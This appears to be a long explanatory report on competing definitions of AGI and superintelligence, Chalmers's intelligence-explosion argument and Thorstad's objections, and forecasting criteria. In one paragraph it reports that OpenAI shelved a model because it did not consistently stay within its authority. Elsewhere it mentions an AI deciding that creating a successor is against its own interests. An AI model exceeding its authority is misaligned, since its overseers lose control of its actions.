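| Marcus, 2022 | No, according to Marcus | Human-level reliability is unproven |
| "Smartest humans" | No | People still beat it in a like-for-like test of new puzzles |

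Chen and colleagues' definition is the easiest to meet. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports that systems from around 2024 reached only the Emerging level in Morris's scheme. Astra is far more capable than those systems, and it excels at research mathematics, where the median skilled adult would do poorly. But excelling at mathematics can't show that it reaches the median on most other tasks.

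Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, whether Astra counts as AGI probably depends on memory. As of August 2026, their website listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model can appear to remember by rereading saved notes or keeping a very long text in view. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. A strict grader might therefore give Astra no points for memories it had to look up.

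Physical work is an obvious obstacle to meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter, and autonomy is another. Help Net Security (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A worker who needs help that often may still be very productive, but few employers would call them highly autonomous.

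The evidence on learning comes mainly from ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of benchmarks that Chollet began. Its puzzles resemble small video games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best models scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Each used a different harness, the software around a model that controls what information it receives, what it can keep track of and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text available to it.

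OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's caution is reasonable even if we accept the higher score, because a system could learn small games quickly and still be slow to learn a language or a trade.

Whether the higher score should be credited to Astra depends on whether the harness counts as part of it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers rarely reveal how the parts work and customers use them together. They admit that this is odd, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. One way to settle this would be to run the same harness, unchanged, on unfamiliar tasks of other kinds. If it helped there too, it could reasonably be treated as part of a more general system, but if it helped only with these puzzles, the score of 62.7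 per cent would be the better guide.

Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived*, published by the newspaper Expansión in September 2026. By the definition he gave in 2022, even very high average scores would not be enough, because AGI must also be reliable. Suppose two assistants each get one answer in ten wrong. One makes mistakes only on unusual questions and warns people when it is unsure, while the other makes them on any kind of question and sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Their average scores are the same, but only the first could safely work without someone checking every answer. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, in which reliability plays a much smaller part.

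A more capable successor might not be more reliable. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't consistently stay within its authority. Burnell and colleagues would treat this as evidence of what a system tends to do, which they separate from what it can do. By most of the definitions above, a machine that regularly exceeded its instructions could still be AGI.

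### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had to deal with these disagreements in a contract. Their 2019 agreement excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights and let OpenAI decide when AGI had arrived, which gave OpenAI a commercial interest in its own decision. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profit, which is easier to check than OpenAI's judgment.

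*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes two later changes. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue until AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. The announcement changed who would decide, but it gave the public no definition for the experts to apply. Two honest panels could have reached opposite decisions about the same model if one used Chen's standard and the other used Hendrycks's.

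In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depend on any technological milestone. Whether a model is AGI therefore matters much less to the two companies than it did. They haven't said why they made the change or whether the panel still has a role. The amendment is not evidence that AGI was near or far away.

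### Hidden values

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, think people disagree about AGI because they disagree about what is worth building. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone generous, for example, conveys that they give a lot and that this is good. Similarly, anyone who lists the abilities that make up intelligence is partly deciding which abilities deserve admiration.

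They find such judgements in several definitions. OpenAI's charter gives weight to work that people pay for, so looking after one's own children counts for little or nothing. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks without explaining why, although making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is no harder to test than many mental tasks. They also define AGI by results instead of humanlike processes, which leaves consciousness out of the definition. They set out to find a neutral common language, but argued that tests should cover things people value besides money, even when those things are harder to measure.

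Choosing what a definition of AGI should measure is a value judgement, but whether a system meets the definition is a question of fact. No experiment can show whether AGI should have to make coffee. An experiment can show whether a model remembers last week's conversation, however much people disagree about how important memory is. Similarly, a council makes a value judgement when it decides how deep a pothole must be to count as dangerous, but it can then measure the pothole. People who share the same values can also disagree about facts, such as whether Astra would learn a trade as well as it learns a game.

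### AGI as a contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts, including art and democracy, as "essentially contested". People who use them competently keep disagreeing about how to apply them, because the concepts are complex and express approval. Aguilera Briones thinks "general intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described, and predicts that better evidence about machines won't be enough to end the dispute.

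He doesn't claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. One is that the rival parties recognise a common exemplar, as painters of different schools might all admire Rembrandt. Hendrycks and colleagues treat humans as the only existing example of general intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general at all, so the fit is doubtful. His prediction may also fail in practice, because a machine could eventually meet every definition anyone takes seriously. People might still disagree about what AGI means, but they would agree that this machine was an example.

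Instead of offering another definition, Aguilera Briones proposes five criteria for judging whether a definition could settle public disputes. He gives each a mark of low, partial or high. His marks for the charter and for the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues are as follows:

| Criterion | Question | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | Could independent people run a test and get the same result? | Partial | High |
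| Generality | Does it require a broad range of tasks, fixed in advance? | Partial | High |
| Autonomy | Is it clear whether the system must act on its own? | Partial | Partial |
| Standard | Is it clear whom or what to compare the system with? | Partial | High |
| Stability | Will the rule mean the same thing in later years? | Partial | Partial |

The marks given to the charter seem fair. The charter mentions autonomy but provides no way to check for it, and someone has to choose which jobs to include in "most economically valuable work."

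Two of the high marks look too generous by Fourati's own rules. A definition gets only a partial mark for testability if an important boundary is missing, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may produce different scores. It gets only a partial mark for its standard if the comparison group needs further explanation, and "well-educated adult" does, because they mean someone who has mastered every area they test. The partial mark for stability is right, since Fourati worked from a total of 58 for GPT-5 and the current version of the paper gives 57.

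With those corrections, the two definitions would differ only on generality. Yet one comes with ten abilities and a large set of sample questions, while the other is a single phrase in a company charter. The label "partial" covers too much for the marks to be useful on their own. The questions are more useful, because anyone who announces AGI has to specify the test and the comparison to answer them. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that he chose and marked the definitions himself, and that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same marks.

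He separately audits who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. OpenAI wrote its charter and has a financial interest in how people apply it, and nobody outside the company has the job of certifying the result. Hendrycks and colleagues have professional reasons to want others to adopt their score, and they did the grading themselves, but he finds no record of money depending on a particular verdict. These findings give a government reason to hesitate before copying a company's definition into law, especially if the government has few experts of its own who could challenge it later. They don't show that either definition is wrong.

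### No definition without a range of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical diagnosis. He argues that calling a system AGI is incomplete, like calling a town "nearby" without saying what it is near. One also has to specify the possible tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. His basic measure of generality is the average

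$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here A is the system, B is its budget of time, memory and other resources, and τ is a task. The distribution μ gives the probability of each task, and Π is the system's score on it. If a system succeeds at 95 per cent of desk tasks and 20 per cent of physical ones, its overall success rate is 87.5 per cent when nine tasks in ten are desk tasks and 57.5 per cent when half are. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, it would count as AGI under the first distribution but not the second.

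Majumdar derives three further results. A very small change in the distribution can turn a system that qualifies into one that doesn't. With finite resources, there is a limit to how far learning on one family of tasks can carry over to others. No computer program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI, so a system can't reliably certify itself as AGI.

The first of these results is less alarming than it sounds, because moving 1 per cent of the probability from some tasks to others can change the average score by at most one percentage point. A verdict based on that average would change only for a system within one point of the pass mark. The average can fall further when every task changes slightly, as with the altered pictures that fool image classifiers. That is a good reason to test a system on variations of a task as well as on the original.

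Ordinary testing remains possible even though certification is impossible. No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, but it is easy to show that a particular program stops by running it until it does. Similarly, examiners could estimate one AI system's success rate quite precisely by giving it thousands of randomly chosen tasks, without needing a method that works for every possible system.

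Majumdar's central point about tasks still stands. He also objects that "human-level" is a sociological comparison, because people vary and have adapted to a narrow range of problems. This is true, but the comparison can still be useful. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can replace a bookkeeper needs to compare it with bookkeepers, and can choose the tasks by looking at the work they do.

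### A term outlived by progress

Toner thinks AGI was once a useful term. In the early 2000s, when AI systems could recognise postcodes or filter spam, it referred to something much broader, and nobody needed to know exactly where AGI began. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud, which looks like a single object from far away. AI has progressed unevenly, and the best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. If progress had been even, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a machine might have met all the definitions at about the same time. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

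She recommends naming the specific change one means. Someone worried about runaway progress could talk about the full automation of AI research. Someone worried about jobs could talk about AI that adapts as well as people do, and someone worried about losing control could talk about AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. For the general idea of AI far beyond today's, she prefers "superintelligence". That term is also vague, but superintelligence is still far enough away that the vagueness is harmless.

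Her advice is good for forecasts, contracts and laws, but that doesn't mean everyone should drop the word. People can talk sensibly about old age without agreeing when it begins. They know that old people need more medical care, that a child isn't old and that a woman of ninety is. A pension scheme has to name an exact age, but "old" still has meaning where no exact age is set. "AGI" can work the same way. A spam filter clearly isn't AGI, and a machine that could learn and do any mental job as well as the people who now do it clearly would be. A government can reasonably prepare for machines of roughly that kind before anyone agrees on a test.

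More specific terms can be vague too. AI research might count as fully automated when no person writes code, when no person chooses the experiments, or when no person decides what to study, and years could pass between these stages. "As adaptable as humans" leaves unclear which humans are meant, just as "human-level" does. But each of Toner's terms concerns one kind of change, which makes misunderstandings easier to notice and correct. "AGI" remains useful for introducing the subject, as long as the people using it are willing to switch to a more exact term when a decision depends on the definition.

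## Definitions of superintelligence and the argument for an intelligence explosion

Toner recommended using "superintelligence" for AI far more advanced than today's, and thought the term's vagueness was harmless because such AI is still some way off. The vagueness matters more in the argument that machines will become superintelligent by designing better machines, because every step requires comparing one system's intelligence with another's.

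### What Good, Bostrom and Chalmers wrote

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea to Alan Turing. In 1951 Turing warned that a machine might think more intelligently than people, who would then feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still turn it off. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (often dated to 1965), defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and claimed that human survival depended on building one early.

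*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes the version from Bostrom's 2014 book, which covers any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom left open how anyone would build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious.

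In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defines "AI" as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

| Term | Compared with | Range | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
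| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any one person | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| Chalmers's AI+ | The most intelligent human | A single measure of intelligence | Any |
| Chalmers's AI++ | The most intelligent human | A single measure of intelligence | At least the gap between that person and a mouse |

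None of these definitions explicitly requires a machine to outperform all of humanity together, but some people use that standard. In March 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. What all humans can do together depends on how they cooperate. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Voting may be a poor way to pool what people know, so his win doesn't show that he knew more about chess than all of them together.

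Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except telling jokes would not be ultraintelligent. It could still be superintelligent under either of Bostrom's definitions. Good's definition also requires a larger margin than his argument does, because a machine only slightly better than people at designing machines may be enough to start a series of ever better machines. Chalmers's AI+ allows for such a small margin.

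The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technologies, that Chalmers had given a talk on the subject without defining AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper defines all three, but only by comparing amounts of intelligence. He assumes at first that some measure of intelligence gives every system a value, and later tries to avoid this assumption. The comparison with a mouse is especially hard to make precise, because no test gives both mice and people a meaningful score.

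El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reserve "ultraintelligence" for AI that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own design. Good left self-improvement out of his definition and tried to derive it from the machine's other abilities. His approach is better, because anyone who includes self-improvement in the definition still has to show that a machine with the other abilities would have it.

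### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, compares them roughly to baking faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, according to the passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). Five hours at that speed equals nearly six years of continuous thought. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem very slow to such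 a mind. Bostrom imagines it watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a cup falls from a table in about 0.4 seconds, which would seem like only a little over an hour at 10,000 times human speed.

EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the collective form as a large number of smaller intellects whose performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". An example would be a network of millions of AI researchers who share results instantly and never duplicate one another's work. It works best on tasks that can be divided among its members. As *Superintelligence 5* notes, someone who thinks ten times as fast could find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

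A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't do at all. The usual comparison is with animals. A dog could not learn to prove Pythagoras' theorem even in a thousand years, and neither could a million dogs. A mind that surpassed ours as ours surpasses a dog's would be an example of a quality superintelligence.

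Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the others. For instance, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. The forms would then differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can ultimately achieve. This depends on whether more time and more minds are enough to discover how to build a better mind, and for dogs they clearly aren't.

### A million copies, a company and a brilliant hacker

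Suppose a company runs a million copies of a system that matches an average professional in every field. No copy is superintelligent, because none surpasses the best people, but the group might count as a collective superintelligence. Working 168 hours a week instead of 40, the copies would provide as much labour as about four million people. UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, so the copies would not vastly outstrip existing science unless they also worked faster or cooperated better. If they ran at a hundred times human speed, they would provide as much labour as about 420 million people, and the case for calling the group a collective superintelligence would be much stronger.

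A large company can already do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner. But it isn't an ultraintelligent machine, because it isn't a machine and doesn't surpass individuals at everything. An airline is no better at telling jokes than its funniest employee. Companies can also be slow. *Superintelligence 5* points out that when someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee reacts no faster than any other person would. The company's intelligence went into hiring and training that employee, perhaps months or years earlier. A collective superintelligence also has to surpass existing companies, so a company would qualify only if it were far ahead of all the others.

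The hardest case to classify is a system that beats everyone at mathematics and hacking but can't run a household. Erler and Müller note that Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, such as Deep Blue at chess and AlphaZero at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. This system would be superintelligent in that limited sense. It would not be ultraintelligent, because running a household involves intellectual activities such as budgeting, planning and settling arguments. Whether it met Bostrom's general definition would depend on how many other abilities it lacked and which domains are "of interest", which may vary with whom the system affects.

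### Whether the "super" lies in the equipment

Some critics think the word "superintelligence" is misleading because the advantages usually cited are faster processing, more memory and the ability to make copies. On this view, a machine with these advantages has better equipment but performs the same mental operations as people do. These critics add that a mind that could never explain its results to people, however patient they were, would not be showing a higher kind of intelligence.

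Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so by his definition a speed superintelligence might not be superintelligent. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, whether that performance comes from a better method or a faster processor.

Better equipment can also produce results that people could never reach on their own. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to answer a question about colouring whole numbers red or blue. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Each step is simple enough for a person to check, but reading the whole proof at an ordinary pace would take more than 250,000 years. People can't in practice do what the computer did, and for many purposes that matters most, even though the critics could fairly say that the computer did nothing mysterious.

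The critics haven't shown that better equipment is the only possible advantage. People can combine ideas in ways that dogs can't, and nobody has established that human brains contain every useful mental operation. Even if our brains do contain them all, a machine might choose among them much better than we do.

### How AI companies use the word

Companies have added adjectives to "superintelligence" to describe whom it should serve. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence", which would help people pursue their own goals, create things and be better friends. A system could do all this without outperforming the best human minds. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence must far surpass those minds, but it need not help anyone.

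In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He favoured systems designed for particular problems and kept within limits, and gave medicine as an example. By Bostrom's standard, a system that surpassed every doctor but did nothing else would be a domain-specific superintelligence. Suleyman's definition also requires good behaviour, so a machine that escaped human control would not qualify, however intelligent it was. The definition describes an aim without showing that it can be achieved.

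Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used "superintelligence" in a sense closer to Bostrom's. In June 2025 he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. He added that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. The second prediction could come true without superintelligence, since a vast number of ordinary systems could together hold most of the world's intellectual capacity.

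Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote about "powerful AI" rather than "superintelligence" in a 2024 essay. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at ten to a hundred times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence and is more specific than most companies' uses of the term.

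### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

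Chalmers divides the argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

He expects the first step within centuries and each of the next two within decades. He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of desire to continue. The absence of that ability would be a reason to reject a premise, not a defeater.

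Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so we should eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that behaved like a person would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which avoids the possible objection that a behavioural copy would not really think. He does this because a machine that only seemed superintelligent would still transform the world.

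**If there is AI, there will be AI+.** This premise depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't obviously extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex wouldn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, since even a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning method or train a system for longer. At least where a system can check its own success, it doesn't need better teachers to surpass humans. AlphaZero, for example, surpassed the best Go players without studying any human games. This is some reason to doubt that a system trained on human writing would level off near human ability.

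**If there is AI+, there will be AI++.** Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creators, and each system creates another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, intelligence will have increased more than a hundredfold. This assumes Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halved each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total increase would never exceed about 21 per cent.

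Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible because small differences in human ability seem to have large effects. His example is that Turing helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing drew on the work of many other people and one large advance doesn't show that the next will be equally large.

An intelligence explosion is different from a speed explosion, in which processors become faster without machines becoming more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a speed explosion in 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the researchers are computers running at the new speed, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits rule this out, as Chalmers acknowledges, but a process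 that stops far short of infinity can still go far beyond human ability.

### Which premises need a single scale of intelligence

The argument as first stated relies on the linear model, in which every mind has a place on one scale, and it requires that "10 per cent more intelligent" mean something on that scale. IQ measures how a person compares with other people, so it can't serve as this scale. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. For example, scores of 100, 110 and 121 rise by growing amounts, but their logarithms rise by equal amounts.

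He then reconstructs the argument without a general measure of intelligence. Let G(x) be how good a system x is at some particular thing, such as AI research, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G in any system that x could create. The argument needs two conditions:

$$G'(\text{us}) > G(\text{us})$$

$$\frac{G'(b)}{G'(a)} \ge \frac{G(b)}{G(a)} \quad \text{whenever } G(b) > G(a)$$

The first condition for an intelligence explosion is that we can build a better AI researcher than ourselves. The second is that a better researcher can build a proportionately better successor, and this has to hold for us and for the systems that follow. If our skill is 1 and we can build a system with a skill of 1.1, that system can build one with a skill of at least 1.21.

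| Step | First version | Version without a single scale |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | A machine matches an average person's intelligence | Not needed |
| There will be AI+ | A machine is more intelligent than anyone | A machine is better than people at AI research |
| There will be AI++ | More intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems | More research skill brings proportionately more ability to build skilled AI researchers |
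| Other abilities also increase | Included in "intelligence" | Requires a separate premise |

A system that could do only AI research could therefore start an explosion in that skill without having human-level breadth. But this version of the argument doesn't show that the result would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because growing skill at AI research might not bring wisdom or social skill.

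Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He answers that research skill doesn't have to bring another ability directly, as long as it brings skill at building systems that have that ability. For example, the brilliant hacker that can't run a household might design a robot that can. This is a good answer for abilities with clear tests, but it is weaker for wisdom, because a designer that can't recognise wisdom may not know when it has built a wise system.

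Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is motivational. People might decide not to build the systems that would lead to one, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its own interests.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed case against the argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks it is an extraordinary claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, and that defenders of the claim have not supplied the strong evidence it requires. Defenders can reply that Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. But 49 generations is still a lot to predict from a few observations.

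Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that by 2014, doubling the density of computer chips required 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist describes the same trend in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required researchers to stack several pristine layers, attach wires in exact positions and then destroy the material underneath. Another participant thinks the main problem is that scientists can't keep up with the number of publications. Machines that share everything they learn might solve that problem, but they would still run out of easy experiments.

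Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks could limit progress. If AI research spends half its time on experiments that can't run any faster, infinitely fast thinkers would only double the rate of progress. Bostrom (2009) suggests in *Superintelligence* that human brain power is arguably the main limit on the development of civilisation. That is plausible in mathematics, but less so in medicine, where trials can take years. AI research is somewhere between the two, because large experiments need both time and expensive chips.

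Thorstad adds that hardware faces physical limits, and that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvements. The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point increase multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Neither scale is the true measure of how well someone plays, so the example can't show whether intelligence would grow slowly or quickly.

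Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of resources, but he expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He also thinks that even a modest rise in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if speed also increased greatly. This reply is reasonable but defends a weaker conclusion than the original argument does.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

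If ideas become harder to find, progress in AI could still either speed up or slow down. Suppose AI systems work twice as fast each time their research skill doubles, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven, and progress will keep accelerating until something else limits it. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second will take eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress will slow down. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

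Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore required only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. This is far below the dividing line, so Thorstad's best-known piece of evidence doesn't rule out an explosion.

The example doesn't support an intelligence explosion either, because it assumes that doubling the skill of AI systems doubles the speed of research. If bottlenecks limited the speedup to 10 per cent, each doubling would take longer than the last even if it required only 15 per cent more work. Thorstad and his opponents therefore disagree largely about how much faster research goes when the researchers improve. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that better software might sustain the loop without better chips, but the estimates they relied on vary widely.

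### AI research by AI systems in 2026

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, because writing code doesn't necessarily involve deciding what the code should do.

Anthropic measured this work more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. These models might overestimate how much of a project another model led, so outside researchers would need to check a sample before anyone relied on the exact figure.

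OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose what to study and often have to step in. This is substantial help with research, but not yet a loop in which machines design their successors on their own.

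Independent evidence suggests that AI systems are better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show how a system could do most of the work in a project without completing the hardest part.

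Ordinary software development also shows signs of bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. If AI research works similarly, a company could produce far more code and experiments while its models improved only slightly faster.

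Measures of overall progress differ on whether AI is speeding up. Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The writer Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) also finds little improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. By contrast, the research organisation METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Epoch's and METR's measures use different scales, so a steady rise on Epoch's is compatible with exponential growth on METR's.

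Even a clear acceleration would not prove that AI was causing it, because companies have also spent much more on chips and researchers. Stronger evidence would come from a developer that produced each generation of models in less time than the last with the same staff and computing power.

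## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

Forecasting when AGI will arrive requires deciding what would count as AGI. Most published dates come from expert surveys and forecasting websites, which each word the question differently. The latest medians range from 2027 to 2098. (A median is the date by which forecasters think an event is as likely as not to have happened.) Some of that range comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and some from differences in what people were asked.

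### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. Each question needs resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer. The concept of AGI doesn't include such rules, so question writers replace it with a list of tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives the original criteria for the site's question about "weakly general AI". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for a harder question about the "first general AI system".

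| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A typical college-educated person could easily pass every test | At least some people could pass every test |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large set of exam questions |
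| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only the first answer |
| Play or handling objects | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions |
| Median, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
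| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The medians come from a list Metaculus published in late October 2026, when each question had nearly two thousand forecasters. Both questions require a single system that can, for example, explain its answers, so a bundle of four separate programs wouldn't qualify.

The tests make disputes easier to settle, but they leave out most of what people mean by general intelligence. Neither list requires a system to run a project for months or to learn a trade. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 per cent chance that the harder question will resolve without what the market's creator would call AGI. That figure is weak evidence, because only a handful of people had bet play money on it. But the creator reasonably worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new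 abilities for itself, might still pass.

The tests can also exclude systems that should count. A brilliant scientist without working hands could not assemble the Ferrari, and AI companies have little commercial reason to train their best models on Montezuma's Revenge. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of that game and the requirement for a unified system. That bet is almost no evidence of how soon machines will be broadly competent. Errors in the exam questions may also be an obstacle. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked in that set, so a system that knew the right answers might still score below 75 per cent in virology.

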